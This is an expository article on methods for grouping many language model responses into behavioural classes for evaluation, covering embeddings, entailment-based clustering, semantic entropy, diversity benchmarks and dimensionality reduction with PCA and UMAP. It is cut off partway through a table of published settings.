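# Grouping language model responses into representative behavioural classes for evaluation

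## Why evaluators reduce many responses to a few classes

Evaluators group responses into representative classes when language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce more text than anyone can read. The evaluator sends prompts to one or more models and keeps every response in a set called the pool. An algorithm sorts the pool into groups of similar responses, and people or other models then read or score only a few from each group. The sorting comes from cluster analysis, a branch of statistics that biologists use to distinguish species and companies use to group customers.

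### One prompt, many responses

A language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next fragment of text and drawing one. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any word. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks unlikely fragments. Even at temperature zero, where it should always pick the most likely fragment, small differences in how the hardware batches and rounds its arithmetic can change the text.

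Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of one model on one prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The choice of prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. If someone runs two prompts once each and one yields more ideas, the difference is quite likely due to chance.

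A model may also refuse a request in one sample and comply in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. A judge (a language model or trained classifier that labels or scores responses) marked each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliances. Some of this variation comes from the judge. A second judge agreed with it on 89.1% of the responses both labelled, and Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes at temperature zero to the judging alone. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

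Rewording a prompt makes responses vary more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that two answers by the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the question was worded the same way and 17.2% of the time when it was worded differently.

Averaging over many runs keeps one unusual response from deciding the result, but the average does not show which kinds of response went into it. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three judges sorted responses to biological research prompts into five classes. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the total. Counting partial answers and non-responses as refusals too raises the rate to 47.3%. Both rates are defensible, but a reader could not learn from either that one response in six was a partial answer.

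So evaluators sample more responses, and the pools get large. *BioTIER* (2026), another test of refusals in biology, runs 542 prompts ten times each on 52 models, for a total of about 280,000 responses. At a minute per response, one person would need more than two working years to read them. Automatically labelling each response "refused" or "did not refuse" is much faster, but it captures only a distinction that evaluators had already thought to check for.

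### How people read many responses at once

For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, including two doctors, three start-up founders or technical chiefs and two artist-researchers. All eight read outputs by hand and said that automatic evaluation was no use for developing their applications. Several had checked whether benchmark scores predicted the best model for their purpose and found no correlation. Many put outputs in a spreadsheet. One founder printed out a thousand outputs and marked which ones worked. Another had a few people go through a pile of outputs in a conference room, and stressed the importance of catching the rare bad one because users lose trust over it.

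Gero and colleagues call the range of tens to hundreds of responses the "mesoscale". This is too many for a chat window but fewer than the thousands in a typical annotation study. Their interface shows every response in full and marks similarities and differences. One feature highlights long strings of text repeated across responses, and another highlights the five most distinctive words in each response. The most elaborate feature, positional diction clustering, groups sentences from different responses that share words and appear at about the same place in the text. It starts with each sentence in its own group and goes through pairs of sentences from most to least similar. It merges a pair's groups if the two sentences are close enough in wording and position, and if at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group come from different responses. Users can view the result as a grid of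 whole responses, with matching sentences in the same colour, or as a column that lists matching sentences one below another, with repeated words in grey.

In a trial with 24 students, the interface made no measurable difference when they chose and edited one of nine draft emails. On a harder task, listing the differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, students found more differences with the interface than with a plain list. They also spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes against 8.8), and students who spent longer found more, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. Eight case studies with people's own material showed some limits. A participant studying trademark confusion could not judge a sentence without its context, and stories and poems varied so much that the clustering found nothing to highlight.

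Two years later, *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported similar views from thirteen researchers. They wanted to know the typical output, the spread and the outliers, and found large blocks of text overwhelming. The paper's tool, GROVE, merges outputs into a graph of shared and branching phrases. In tests, GROVE helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, but they answered questions about what the outputs contained more accurately with a plain list.

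Both tools keep all the text available to read, which is workable for a hundred responses. With a hundred thousand, somebody has to choose which ones to read. Policy Projector, a related system reviewed in *Evalet* (2025), partly addresses this by laying out prompts and responses on a plane, where users can explore common groups, classify them and write policies about them.

### Clusters and behavioural classes

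To group responses by computer, the evaluator first turns each one into numbers. The usual choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts of similar meaning tend to get nearby lists. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is a common measure of how near they are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the result is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Whether a value is high depends on the responses being compared. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes a claim that models' metaphors for time form just two clusters. It reports a median of about 0.11 for responses to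 unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 for responses that give different ideas in answer to the same prompt.

A cluster is a set of responses that an algorithm groups together because they are similar on some chosen measure. A behavioural class is a kind of response that matters to the evaluation, such as refusing, or complying but adding a warning. Clusters often don't match behavioural classes.

Suppose three models are asked how to get into a locked car. The first declines in one sentence. The second declines in three paragraphs that discuss car locks, the law and how to find a locksmith. The third also writes three paragraphs on car locks and the law, but in the middle it explains how to open the door. An evaluator who cares about refusals wants the first two responses in one class. An algorithm that works on embeddings may well group the two long responses instead, because they share a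 topic, vocabulary and structure, and put the short refusal in a different class.

Both kinds of refusal are common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, includes 144 bare ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o, of which 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons. Length can also affect similarity by itself. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. Average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 for the shortest versions to 0.968 for the longest with one embedding model, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with another. It barely changed with a third, so the effect depends on the choice of model. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) adds that the embeddings of longer texts move closer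 together mainly when each text mixes different content, as a response that surrounds instructions with warnings does.

Clusters can differ greatly from meaningful categories. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a model's internal activations to sort sentences from its written reasoning into 12 clusters, then compared the clusters with separate labels for the function of each sentence. The match was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper refers to the clusters by number and does not treat them as categories, which is sensible given the weak match.

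A clustering algorithm can work correctly and still fail to recover meaningful categories. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, points out that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster, and that a meaningful category need not form one. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey so similarly that no clustering of the answers will separate the two sexes. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) makes the same point with two labelled classes packed so closely that they should count as a single cluster.

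Evaluators therefore need to check whether a cluster matches a behavioural class by having people or a judge label some of its members. A judge can pick up things that embeddings miss. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an AI argued for a position in conversations with people. A judge's ratings of how far each person's stance had moved correlated modestly with the attitude change that the person reported, but scores computed from embeddings did not.

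### The procedure

A representative is a response that stands for its class when people or models read or score the results. The class share is the fraction of the pool that belongs to a class. If 830 of 1,000 responses are refusals, the class share of refusals is 0.83.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Prompts, models and settings such as temperature | The pool |
| Represent | The pool | One embedding, or other description, per response |
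| Reduce dimensions | Long lists of numbers | Shorter lists that keep most of the differences |
| Cluster | The shorter lists | A cluster for each response, or a tree of possible groupings |
| Choose the number of classes | Coarser and finer groupings of the pool | One grouping to work with |
| Choose representatives | The responses in each class | One or a few responses per class |
| Score | The representatives and the class shares | Labels, ratings or an estimate for the whole pool |

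In practice the steps overlap. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, is a typical example. A judge first rated whether each response worsened, improved or did not change the simulated person's situation. The researchers then embedded the harmful responses and tried several numbers of clusters, choosing the one with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. They split each cluster again in the same way, and a language model read representative samples from each cluster and wrote a short description of the failure. The researchers used the clusters to explain the harmful responses rather than to count them.

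Early steps limit what later ones can do. If the embeddings put the long refusal on top of the long compliance, no clustering algorithm can separate them. The choice of algorithm also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that a method that builds clusters from dense regions left 77.1% of sentences unclustered, whereas the method finally chosen assigned every sentence to a cluster.

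### What the representatives are for

Evaluators want representatives for at least three purposes, and a good choice for one can be a bad choice for another.

The simplest purpose is to show people the range of what a model does. The representatives should therefore differ from one another, and each should be easy to recognise as a typical case. A class with 2% of the responses is as worth showing as one with 80%. Grouping mistakes do little harm here. If curt and long refusals end up in separate classes, the reader loses a few seconds reading a second refusal.

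Estimating how often a behaviour occurs is more demanding because the result depends on the class shares. Suppose four classes have shares of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the representative of the largest refuses while the other three comply. Counting each representative once gives a refusal rate of 25%, while weighting them by class share gives 90%. Even the weighted rate is right only if the other responses in each class behave, on balance, as their representative does. If they don't, the error can be large. Whether a representative is vivid or typical in style doesn't affect the estimate, as long as its label is right for its class.

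When evaluators look for behaviour that nobody expected, the requirements are reversed and a typical response is nearly useless. The interesting responses are assumed to be odd, and they may sit at the edge of a large cluster or belong to none. Reading at random is likely to miss them. If 3 responses in a pool of 1,000 are alarming, a person who reads 50 has about a 14% chance of seeing even one. A judge with a fixed list of labels won't help much either, because the behaviour isn't on the list.

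Hennig distinguishes between clustering that divides data for practical convenience and clustering that aims to discover real structure. A convenient division is enough for an evaluator who only wants to show a model's range, but an evaluator who reports a new kind of failure claims that the cluster exists in the model's behaviour, and has to rule out that the embedding model or the clustering algorithm produced it.

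## Deciding what makes two responses alike

Every clustering algorithm uses a measure of similarity, which limits the classes it can produce. Before choosing an algorithm, the evaluator has to decide what to compare and what should count as alike.

### What to compare

A response can do several things at once. For example, it may decline to open the car, warn about the law and recommend a locksmith. The obvious unit to cluster is the whole response, which puts each response in one cluster and makes the class shares add up to 1, but a single cluster can't record all three behaviours.

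The alternative is to split responses into parts. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) drew up 193 questions about partners who track phones, take over accounts or install spyware, and used them to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner violence. To see how much each model knew, they clustered "advice imperatives", the instructions a response gives the reader. Comparing instructions makes it easier to notice when a model repeats advice where it doesn't help. For example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic, in eight answers about spyware on phones, and a password change in three answers about harassment on social media.

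However, you can't find what a response leaves out by clustering its pieces. The study also found that 60% of responses lacked critical safety warnings. Someone has to read the whole response to notice that a warning is missing, because there is no instruction to cluster.

*Evalet* clusters descriptions of what the pieces do instead of their wording. The user writes a criterion, such as age appropriateness. A language model picks out the fragments of each response that bear on it, writes a short label for what each fragment does, and rates that function as good or bad. The software then embeds the labels and clusters them. In an explanation of the immune system for a child, the phrases "shooting their special microscopic guns" and "move like giant armored tanks" share almost no words, but they are grouped together because both count as war imagery. Under a different criterion, engagement,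 the fragment about guns counts as personification, so its class depends on the criterion.

The method depends on labels that don't mention the topic. Most of the models the researchers tried wrote labels tied to the topic, which made it hard to match fragments from responses on different topics. They chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it wrote such labels less often. They also tested the extraction on passages where people had marked errors. The model found 90% of the marked sentences, but only 61% of the sentences it extracted matched a mark. Fragments can also lose their context. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the system flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful.

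Splitting up responses also changes the class shares. If 50 short responses contain 2 instructions each and 50 long ones contain 10 each, the long responses supply 500 of the 600 instructions, or 83%, although they are only half the pool. To report how common a piece of advice is, the evaluator should count the responses that contain it at least once.

The unit can also be an entire model. Suppose a judge scores every answer from 0 to 1. The cumulative distribution of a model's scores gives, for each value x, the fraction of its answers that score x or less, and an evaluator can compare two models by the area between their curves. If model A scores 0.5 on every answer, while model B scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest, both average 0.5. The area between their curves is 0.5, so clustering can still separate the steady model from the erratic one. The resulting clusters are groups of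 models, and a representative would be a typical model. The curves don't show why an answer scored badly, so a model that refuses too much and a model that invents facts can have the same curve.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also group responses by the mechanism that produced them, but most evaluators have only the text.

### Distance between embeddings

To turn cosine similarity into a distance, subtract it from 1:

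d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so their cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Some clustering algorithms need straight-line distance instead. If the evaluator first scales every embedding to length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, |a − b|² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)), so both distances rank pairs in the same order.

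Someone still has to decide how small a distance counts as "the same". In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) grouped repeated answers to factual questions to detect hallucinations, which are answers a model has made up. They tried similarity cut-offs from 0.70 to 0.95 and found that results improved up to 0.95, a distance of 0.05. Stricter cut-offs made the results worse. That figure won't carry over to other pools of responses, because many of their answers were only a few words long and they embedded the question with each answer, so every pair shared some text. Average similarity also varies widely between embedding models, as Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments.

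An embedding summarises everything in a text, including its topic, whether or not the evaluator cares about it. Prakash and colleagues had this problem when they used cosine similarity to find the questions on Reddit and Quora closest to questions from the research literature. Some of the results seemed to come from would-be abusers, including one that asked for spyware that works on a particular iPhone. A victim who wants to detect spyware and a partner who wants to install it use much the same vocabulary. The researchers had to tell them apart by reading, and 54 of the 193 questions in the final set are flagged for possible bad intent.

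One way to reduce the effect of topic is to cluster the responses to each prompt separately. Another is to subtract the average embedding of all responses to a prompt from each response's embedding, which leaves only how that response differs from the others. But if a model refuses a prompt every time, the average also encodes the refusal, so subtracting it removes the behaviour the evaluator wanted to find.

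Length is harder to remove. Cutting all responses to the same number of words makes them more comparable, but it could delete the instructions in the locked-car example, which came in the middle of a long answer. Style also affects the embeddings, through headings, bullet points, apologies and stock openings. If a pool mixes models with different habits, the clusters may simply separate the models. Stripping the formatting before embedding helps a little, and tabulating the clusters against model, prompt and response length is also useful. A cluster made up almost entirely of one model's long answers may still be a real behaviour, but someone should read a few of the answers before reporting it as one.

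### Entailment in both directions

Entailment gives a yes-or-no test of whether two responses are equivalent, whereas embeddings measure how similar they are. A natural language inference model classifies a second text as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. If each text follows from the other, the pair counts as equivalent. For example, "Rhinoviruses cause most colds" and "most colds come from rhinoviruses" pass this test despite their different word order.

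Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses two-way entailment to detect hallucinations. The evaluator asks a model the same question several times, groups the equivalent answers and computes

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If they split 6, 3 and 1, H is 0.90 (with natural logarithms). A high value means that the model keeps changing its answer, which suggests that it is guessing.

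The grouping is usually greedy, meaning that the algorithm places each response once and never revises its decision. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, describe a common version:

1. Open a cluster with the first response and keep that response as the cluster's reference.
2. Take the next response and compare it with the reference of each existing cluster.
3. If it is equivalent to one of them, add it to that cluster.
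4. If it matches none, open a new cluster with this response as its reference.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no responses remain.

Grouping 11 responses by entailment takes 10 comparisons if they all match and 55 if they all differ. Grouping 10,000 responses can take up to about 50 million comparisons, each of which needs two runs of the entailment model. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that clustering embeddings was 60 times faster for 200 answers to a question.

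The greedy procedure gives the same clusters regardless of the order of the responses only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Logical equivalence is transitive, but a classifier's matches may not be. For example, a classifier might match "I can't help with that" to "I can't help with that, but a locksmith can", and match the second response to "A locksmith can help with that", but not match the first response to the third.

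*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives an example with dates. Suppose a rule treats a missing month or day as compatible with anything. Then "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. If "2000" comes first, all three dates join one cluster. If one of the full dates comes first, "2000" joins it and the other full date gets its own cluster. The same three answers can therefore produce three different groupings depending on their order, with an entropy of 0 for the single cluster and 0.64 for either split.

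Embeddings have the same problem once the evaluator applies a cut-off. If three embeddings point in directions 15 degrees apart, the cosine distance between neighbours is 0.034, which is under SINdex's limit of 0.05, but the distance between the outer two is 0.134. Merging every chain of matching pairs would remove the effect of order, but one ambiguous response could then join two groups that have little in common.

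Bouchard and colleagues tested how much order matters in practice. For each of two models, they took 100 Python and 100 SQL problems, shuffled the sampled answers ten times and clustered them again each time. They then checked how well the clusters predicted whether the code was correct, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). For measures based on clusters, AUROC varied by 2 to 7 points between shuffles. Some of that variation came from the judge giving different verdicts when asked again, since a score that doesn't depend on order also varied by up to 6 points. Order therefore did little harm to the prediction of errors, but the test didn't check whether the same responses stayed together. An evaluator who wants to name and report the classes should shuffle the pool a few times and see which pairs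 stay together.

Entailment can also fail by merging responses that differ. The same study gave five models 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, and collected one main answer and ten further samples per problem. A standard entailment model put all eleven answers in a single cluster for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, although the answers were far from equivalent. The models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 91% on Python and from 21% to 45% on SQL. The entailment model was trained on ordinary sentences and could not identify what the programs did, so entropy predicted errors in Python no better than chance for four of the five models. The entailment model's raw probabilities of contradiction did better, at 0.70 to 0.71 on Python, which shows that some useful information was lost when they were reduced to verdicts.

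Short answers cause wrong merges too. Chejarla ran a small entailment model on 297,463 pairs of answers to trivia and search questions, and it merged 9,812 of them. One person checked a random 200 of those merges and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 13%. Ten of the 16 were pairs of unrelated names, such as "bagpuss" and "casper". A larger model might avoid most of these. The audit covered only merges, so it doesn't measure how many equivalent answers the model kept apart.

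Abdaljalil and colleagues give an example of that kind of error. Asked for the third planet from the sun, a model gives six answers: "It is Earth", "The answer is Earth", "I think it could be Earth", "The answer is Saturn", "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" and "Mars". Clustering the embeddings gives three groups, one per planet. Two-way entailment merges only one pair, which leaves five groups. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" implies that the answer is Saturn, but "The answer is Saturn" doesn't mention Earth, so the implication runs only one way. The extra groups raise the entropy from 1.01 to 1.56 and make the model look less certain than it is. But grouping by planet puts "I think it could be Earth" with "It is Earth", which would be a mistake in an evaluation of how models express doubt.

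One example doesn't show which measure is better. The paper also reports AUROC gains of up to 9.3% over semantic entropy on four sets of questions, with models from 2023. But it counted an answer as correct if the answer's embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to the true answer's, which may favour a method that also groups answers by embedding similarity.

### Functional equivalence

A more direct approach is to define likeness by what the responses are for, then train or instruct a model to recognise it. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure how varied models' answers are when many answers would be fine, as with "Tell me a riddle". It treats two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are therefore equivalent.

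The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human label 79% of the time. With so few test pairs, the true figure could be from 70% to 86%. They had also tried three standard measures of text overlap and similarity, but these diverged from people's judgments.

To form classes, the software compares each new response with a random member of every existing class and puts it in the first class that matches. If none matches, the response starts a new class. The benchmark's main count, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k responses. In tests of models that are now old, with ten responses per prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 classes, GPT-4o 2.88 and the very small Llama-3.2-1B 6.74.

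Errors on pairs can add up in this count. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of pairs in either direction, independently. Ten equivalent responses would then yield 2.0 classes on average, because some would fail to match the class they belong in. Ten completely different responses would yield only 5.5, because each new response could falsely match any existing class. The actual errors can't follow this pattern exactly, since Llama-3.2-1B scored above 5.5, but the count probably overstates the variety of repetitive models and understates that of varied ones.

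Length is also a problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that the original classifier could take in only 512 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words, so it cannot separate two long responses that differ only after that point. They used the same labelled pairs to train a version that accepts 8,192 tokens, so that they could reward a model for varied answers during training.

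People could reasonably disagree about another of their results. They asked the model for one shop that sells leather wallets. Before the training, it said Amazon all four times, which is clearly one class. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a user who only wanted the name of a shop would gain nothing from the second one.

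For code, Bouchard and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so they used a language model to judge whether each pair was equivalent. Entropy based on these judgements reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on Python, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the cosine similarity of code embeddings. The gap was much smaller on Java.

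They checked the opinions by running the code. For the strongest and weakest of the five models, all the programs gave the same results in at least 93% of clusters with more than one program. Wrongly separated programs were more common. In Python, 10% to 18% of the programs that behaved identically on the tests ended up outside the main cluster for that behaviour. The figure for SQL was 42% to 45%, but this is an upper limit, because the check only showed whether each query was correct. For detecting errors, splitting too much is safer than grouping too much, because it makes the model look uncertain rather than confident. But it inflates the count for an evaluator who wants to know how many distinct solutions a model produces.

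### Choosing a measure for refusals

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The table applies four questions about refusals to the three responses in the locked-car example: the curt refusal, the long refusal and the long compliant answer.

| Question | Unit | Two units are alike if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse? | Whole response | Both withhold the method, or both give it | The two refusals together, the compliant answer apart |
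| What could a user gain from the responses? | Whole response | Someone who has read one would gain nothing from the other | Three separate classes |
| What reasons does the model give for refusing? | A sentence that gives a reason | They give the same kind of reason | Only the long refusal has anything to group |
| Does the model reuse stock refusals? | Whole response | The wording is nearly the same | Three separate classes |

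Embeddings are a poor choice for measuring the refusal rate because the two long responses share so much text. Two-way entailment has the same problem as with Saturn, because the long refusal implies the short one but not the reverse. A judge with a written rule is more suitable. The rule has to cover partial answers, since how they were treated made a large difference to the refusal rate in *RefusalBench*.

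The other questions need different tools. A classifier like the one in NoveltyBench suits the question of what users could gain, though it would need new training pairs that include refusals. To compare reasons, the evaluator can extract the relevant sentences and label them as *Evalet* does, so that "this could be illegal" and "I don't want to help anyone break the law" are grouped together. Embeddings work well for stock wording, and for GPT-4o's bare refusals, most of which are identical, an exact text match would find most of the repetition.

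The evaluator should test any similarity measure on pairs of responses from the pool, which people have labelled as alike or different for the question at hand. Random pairs make a bad test because a useless measure can score well on them. If 90% of responses refuse and the rest comply, a measure that calls every pair alike would be right about 82% of random pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). The test should include many hard pairs, such as a long refusal and a long compliant answer on the same topic, or a short refusal and a long refusal.

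A test of the similarity measure should count wrong merges and wrong splits separately, because they affect the results differently. If the measure splits refusals into two classes, the estimated refusal rate stays the same as long as both classes get the right label. If it merges compliant answers into a class of refusals, the representative will probably be a refusal, and every compliant answer in that class will then count as a refusal.

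## Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering

An embedding is a long list of numbers, each of which is a dimension. In *Beyond Job Titles*, Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026) clustered job advertisements using six embedding models, whose embeddings had from 384 to 1,536 dimensions. Evaluators often reduce the number of dimensions before clustering.

Reducing the number of dimensions reduces the computation needed to compare embeddings. This computation grows with the embeddings' length, so going from 1,024 dimensions to 5 cuts it by a factor of about 200. People also reduce embeddings to two dimensions so that they can plot the pool of responses.

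The statistical reason for reducing dimensions is that distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added. Suppose every dimension were independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. The squared distance between two random points would then have a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its average, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 100% for 2 dimensions but only about 5% for 768, so each point would be about the same distance from nearly all the others. The effect is weaker for real embeddings because their dimensions are correlated, and whether reduction helps in practice has to be tested.

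Reducing dimensions for clustering and reducing them for viewing are separate tasks. A clustering algorithm can work in 10 or 100 dimensions, which leave more room to keep groups apart than two do. He and Lou (2026), in *Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools*, clustered 15,934 publications in ten dimensions and made a separate two-dimensional map for readers. *Personality Differences Drive Conversational Dynamics* (2024) clustered turns of conversation on a two-dimensional map, after spreading it out to make topics easier to separate. Some of its nine clusters were catch-alls with no clear topic. The two clusters of time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute also come from a two-dimensional picture.

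### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the pool's average embedding from every embedding.
2. Find the direction along which the centred points have the greatest variance. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.
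3. Keep the first m directions and project the points onto them, so that each response becomes a list of m positions.
4. Report the share of the variance kept, which is (λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), where λ₁ is the variance along the first direction and d is the original number of dimensions.

A high share of retained variance can be misleading. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. Direction 1 reflects length and has a variance of 25. Refusals and compliant answers have the same average length. Direction 2 reflects whether the model refused. Half the responses are refusals, with a mean of +1 along this direction, and the other half are compliant answers, with a mean of −1. The variance within each class is 1, so the total variance along direction 2 is 1 + 1² = 2.

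If the evaluator keeps one component, PCA picks direction 1. This keeps 25/27 of the variance, or about 93%, but loses all of the difference between refusing and complying. With normally distributed data, a cut at zero along direction 2 would have sorted 84% of the responses correctly, while no cut along direction 1 does better than chance.

Skipping PCA wouldn't necessarily help. K-means, a common algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centroids, searches for the split that removes the most variance. Separating short from long responses removes about 15.9 of the 27 units of variance, while separating the classes removes about 1.4, so k-means with two clusters would still split by length. But the data would keep direction 2, which another algorithm could use.

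PCA may drop a direction that separates a rare behaviour very cleanly, because small classes contribute less to the variance than large ones. If a class makes up a share p of the responses and its mean lies a distance D from the mean of the others, the difference between the means adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. A class with half the responses adds 0.25D², while one with 2% adds about 0.02D², roughly a thirteenth as much.

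Two principal components keep very little of the variance in real text. In Cao and colleagues' advertisement data, they accounted for only 11.6% to 14.8% of it. Keeping more components doesn't guarantee that each text keeps the same nearest neighbours. *ULTRA* (2026), a search and recommendation system for Urdu text, chose PCA as the best reduction method it tried, but searches on the shortened embeddings matched only about 65% of the full-length results for headlines and 75% for longer content.

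PCA may be no better than simple truncation, which keeps only the first few numbers of each embedding. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that the two gave about the same clustering scores. Scores fell gradually with every method as the dimensions were cut.

### UMAP and t-SNE

PCA can only project onto straight directions. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, is designed instead to keep each point near its original neighbours, even if that means bending the space:

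1. For each response, find its k nearest neighbours and link it to them. The evaluator chooses k, the neighbour count.
2. Give each link the weight exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest one. The software sets σ separately for each response so that its weights add up to log₂ k. If two responses link to each other with weights a and b, the combined weight is a + b − ab.
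3. Place the points in the chosen number of dimensions. Pull linked pairs together according to their weights, push randomly chosen pairs apart, and repeat until the layout settles.

A low neighbour count brings out fine detail but may split a class, while a high one emphasises the broad arrangement. The minimum distance sets how tightly points can pack. A value of zero produces dense clumps, which suit clustering, and a higher value spreads the points out so that people can see them more easily.

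Because of step 2, the size of a clump in the picture doesn't show how dense it is. Suppose one response has three neighbours at distances 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and another has three at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. σ adjusts to each response, so the links get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 in both cases. UMAP may therefore draw a set of near-identical refusals about as large as a set of answers that are ten times as far apart.

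The gaps are unreliable because of step 3. If no links connect two clusters, the layout only pushes them apart, and it does so in the same way whether they were originally close or distant. For example, *ClusterGraph* (2024) marked ten clusters on a UMAP picture of ten-dimensional data, then measured the distances between them in the original space. One cluster sat apart in the top left corner of the picture but was not an outlier in the data. Another, which UMAP had placed near the centre, was much farther away than it looked.

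Reducing the number of dimensions can also separate neighbouring points. In tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP sometimes placed close pairs far apart. *FADEx* (2026) shows that one point's original neighbours can be scattered across the whole plot while another's stay together, so a plot can be accurate in some areas and wrong in others.

A review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), measured how much the ratio of distances after reduction to the original distances varies between pairs of points, with 0 being perfect. UMAP scored from 0.20 to 0.36 on four datasets and PCA from 0.21 to 0.39, so distances in a PCA plot are no more reliable than those in a UMAP plot. A score of 0.20 means that the ratio typically differs from its average by about 45%.

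t-SNE is an older method that also arranges points so that neighbours stay close, and people use it mainly for pictures. *ActUp* (2023) found that changing one normalisation step lets t-SNE reproduce UMAP's layouts and the reverse, so the same cautions apply. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), t-SNE spread out the densest areas of the data and drew the sparsest as the tightest clumps.

### Published settings

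An early design for grouping text with language models combined PCA and UMAP. Katz, Fleming and Main (2024), in *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning*, broke simulated survey answers into short summary points and embedded them. They used PCA to reduce the embeddings from 1,024 dimensions to about 100 to 120, keeping 90% of the variance, and then used UMAP to reduce them to five.

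*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared what people and simulated users talk about with chatbots, and projected both groups' messages into one shared UMAP space before clustering them. An evaluator comparing two models should do the same, since positions in two separately fitted spaces aren't comparable. The human participants came from an earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which used UMAP to reduce the embeddings of people's opening prompts from 768 dimensions to 20, with a minimum distance of 0, before clustering.

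In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) clustered the weaknesses that human reviewers and three language models found in 300 conference papers. They tried 25 combinations of UMAP settings and chose the one with the highest trustworthiness, but don't report which it was.

| Study | Reduction before clustering | Clustering method |
|---|---|---|
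| Katz and colleagues | PCA to 90% of variance, then UMAP to 5 dimensions | Agglomerative, which merges the closest groups step by step |
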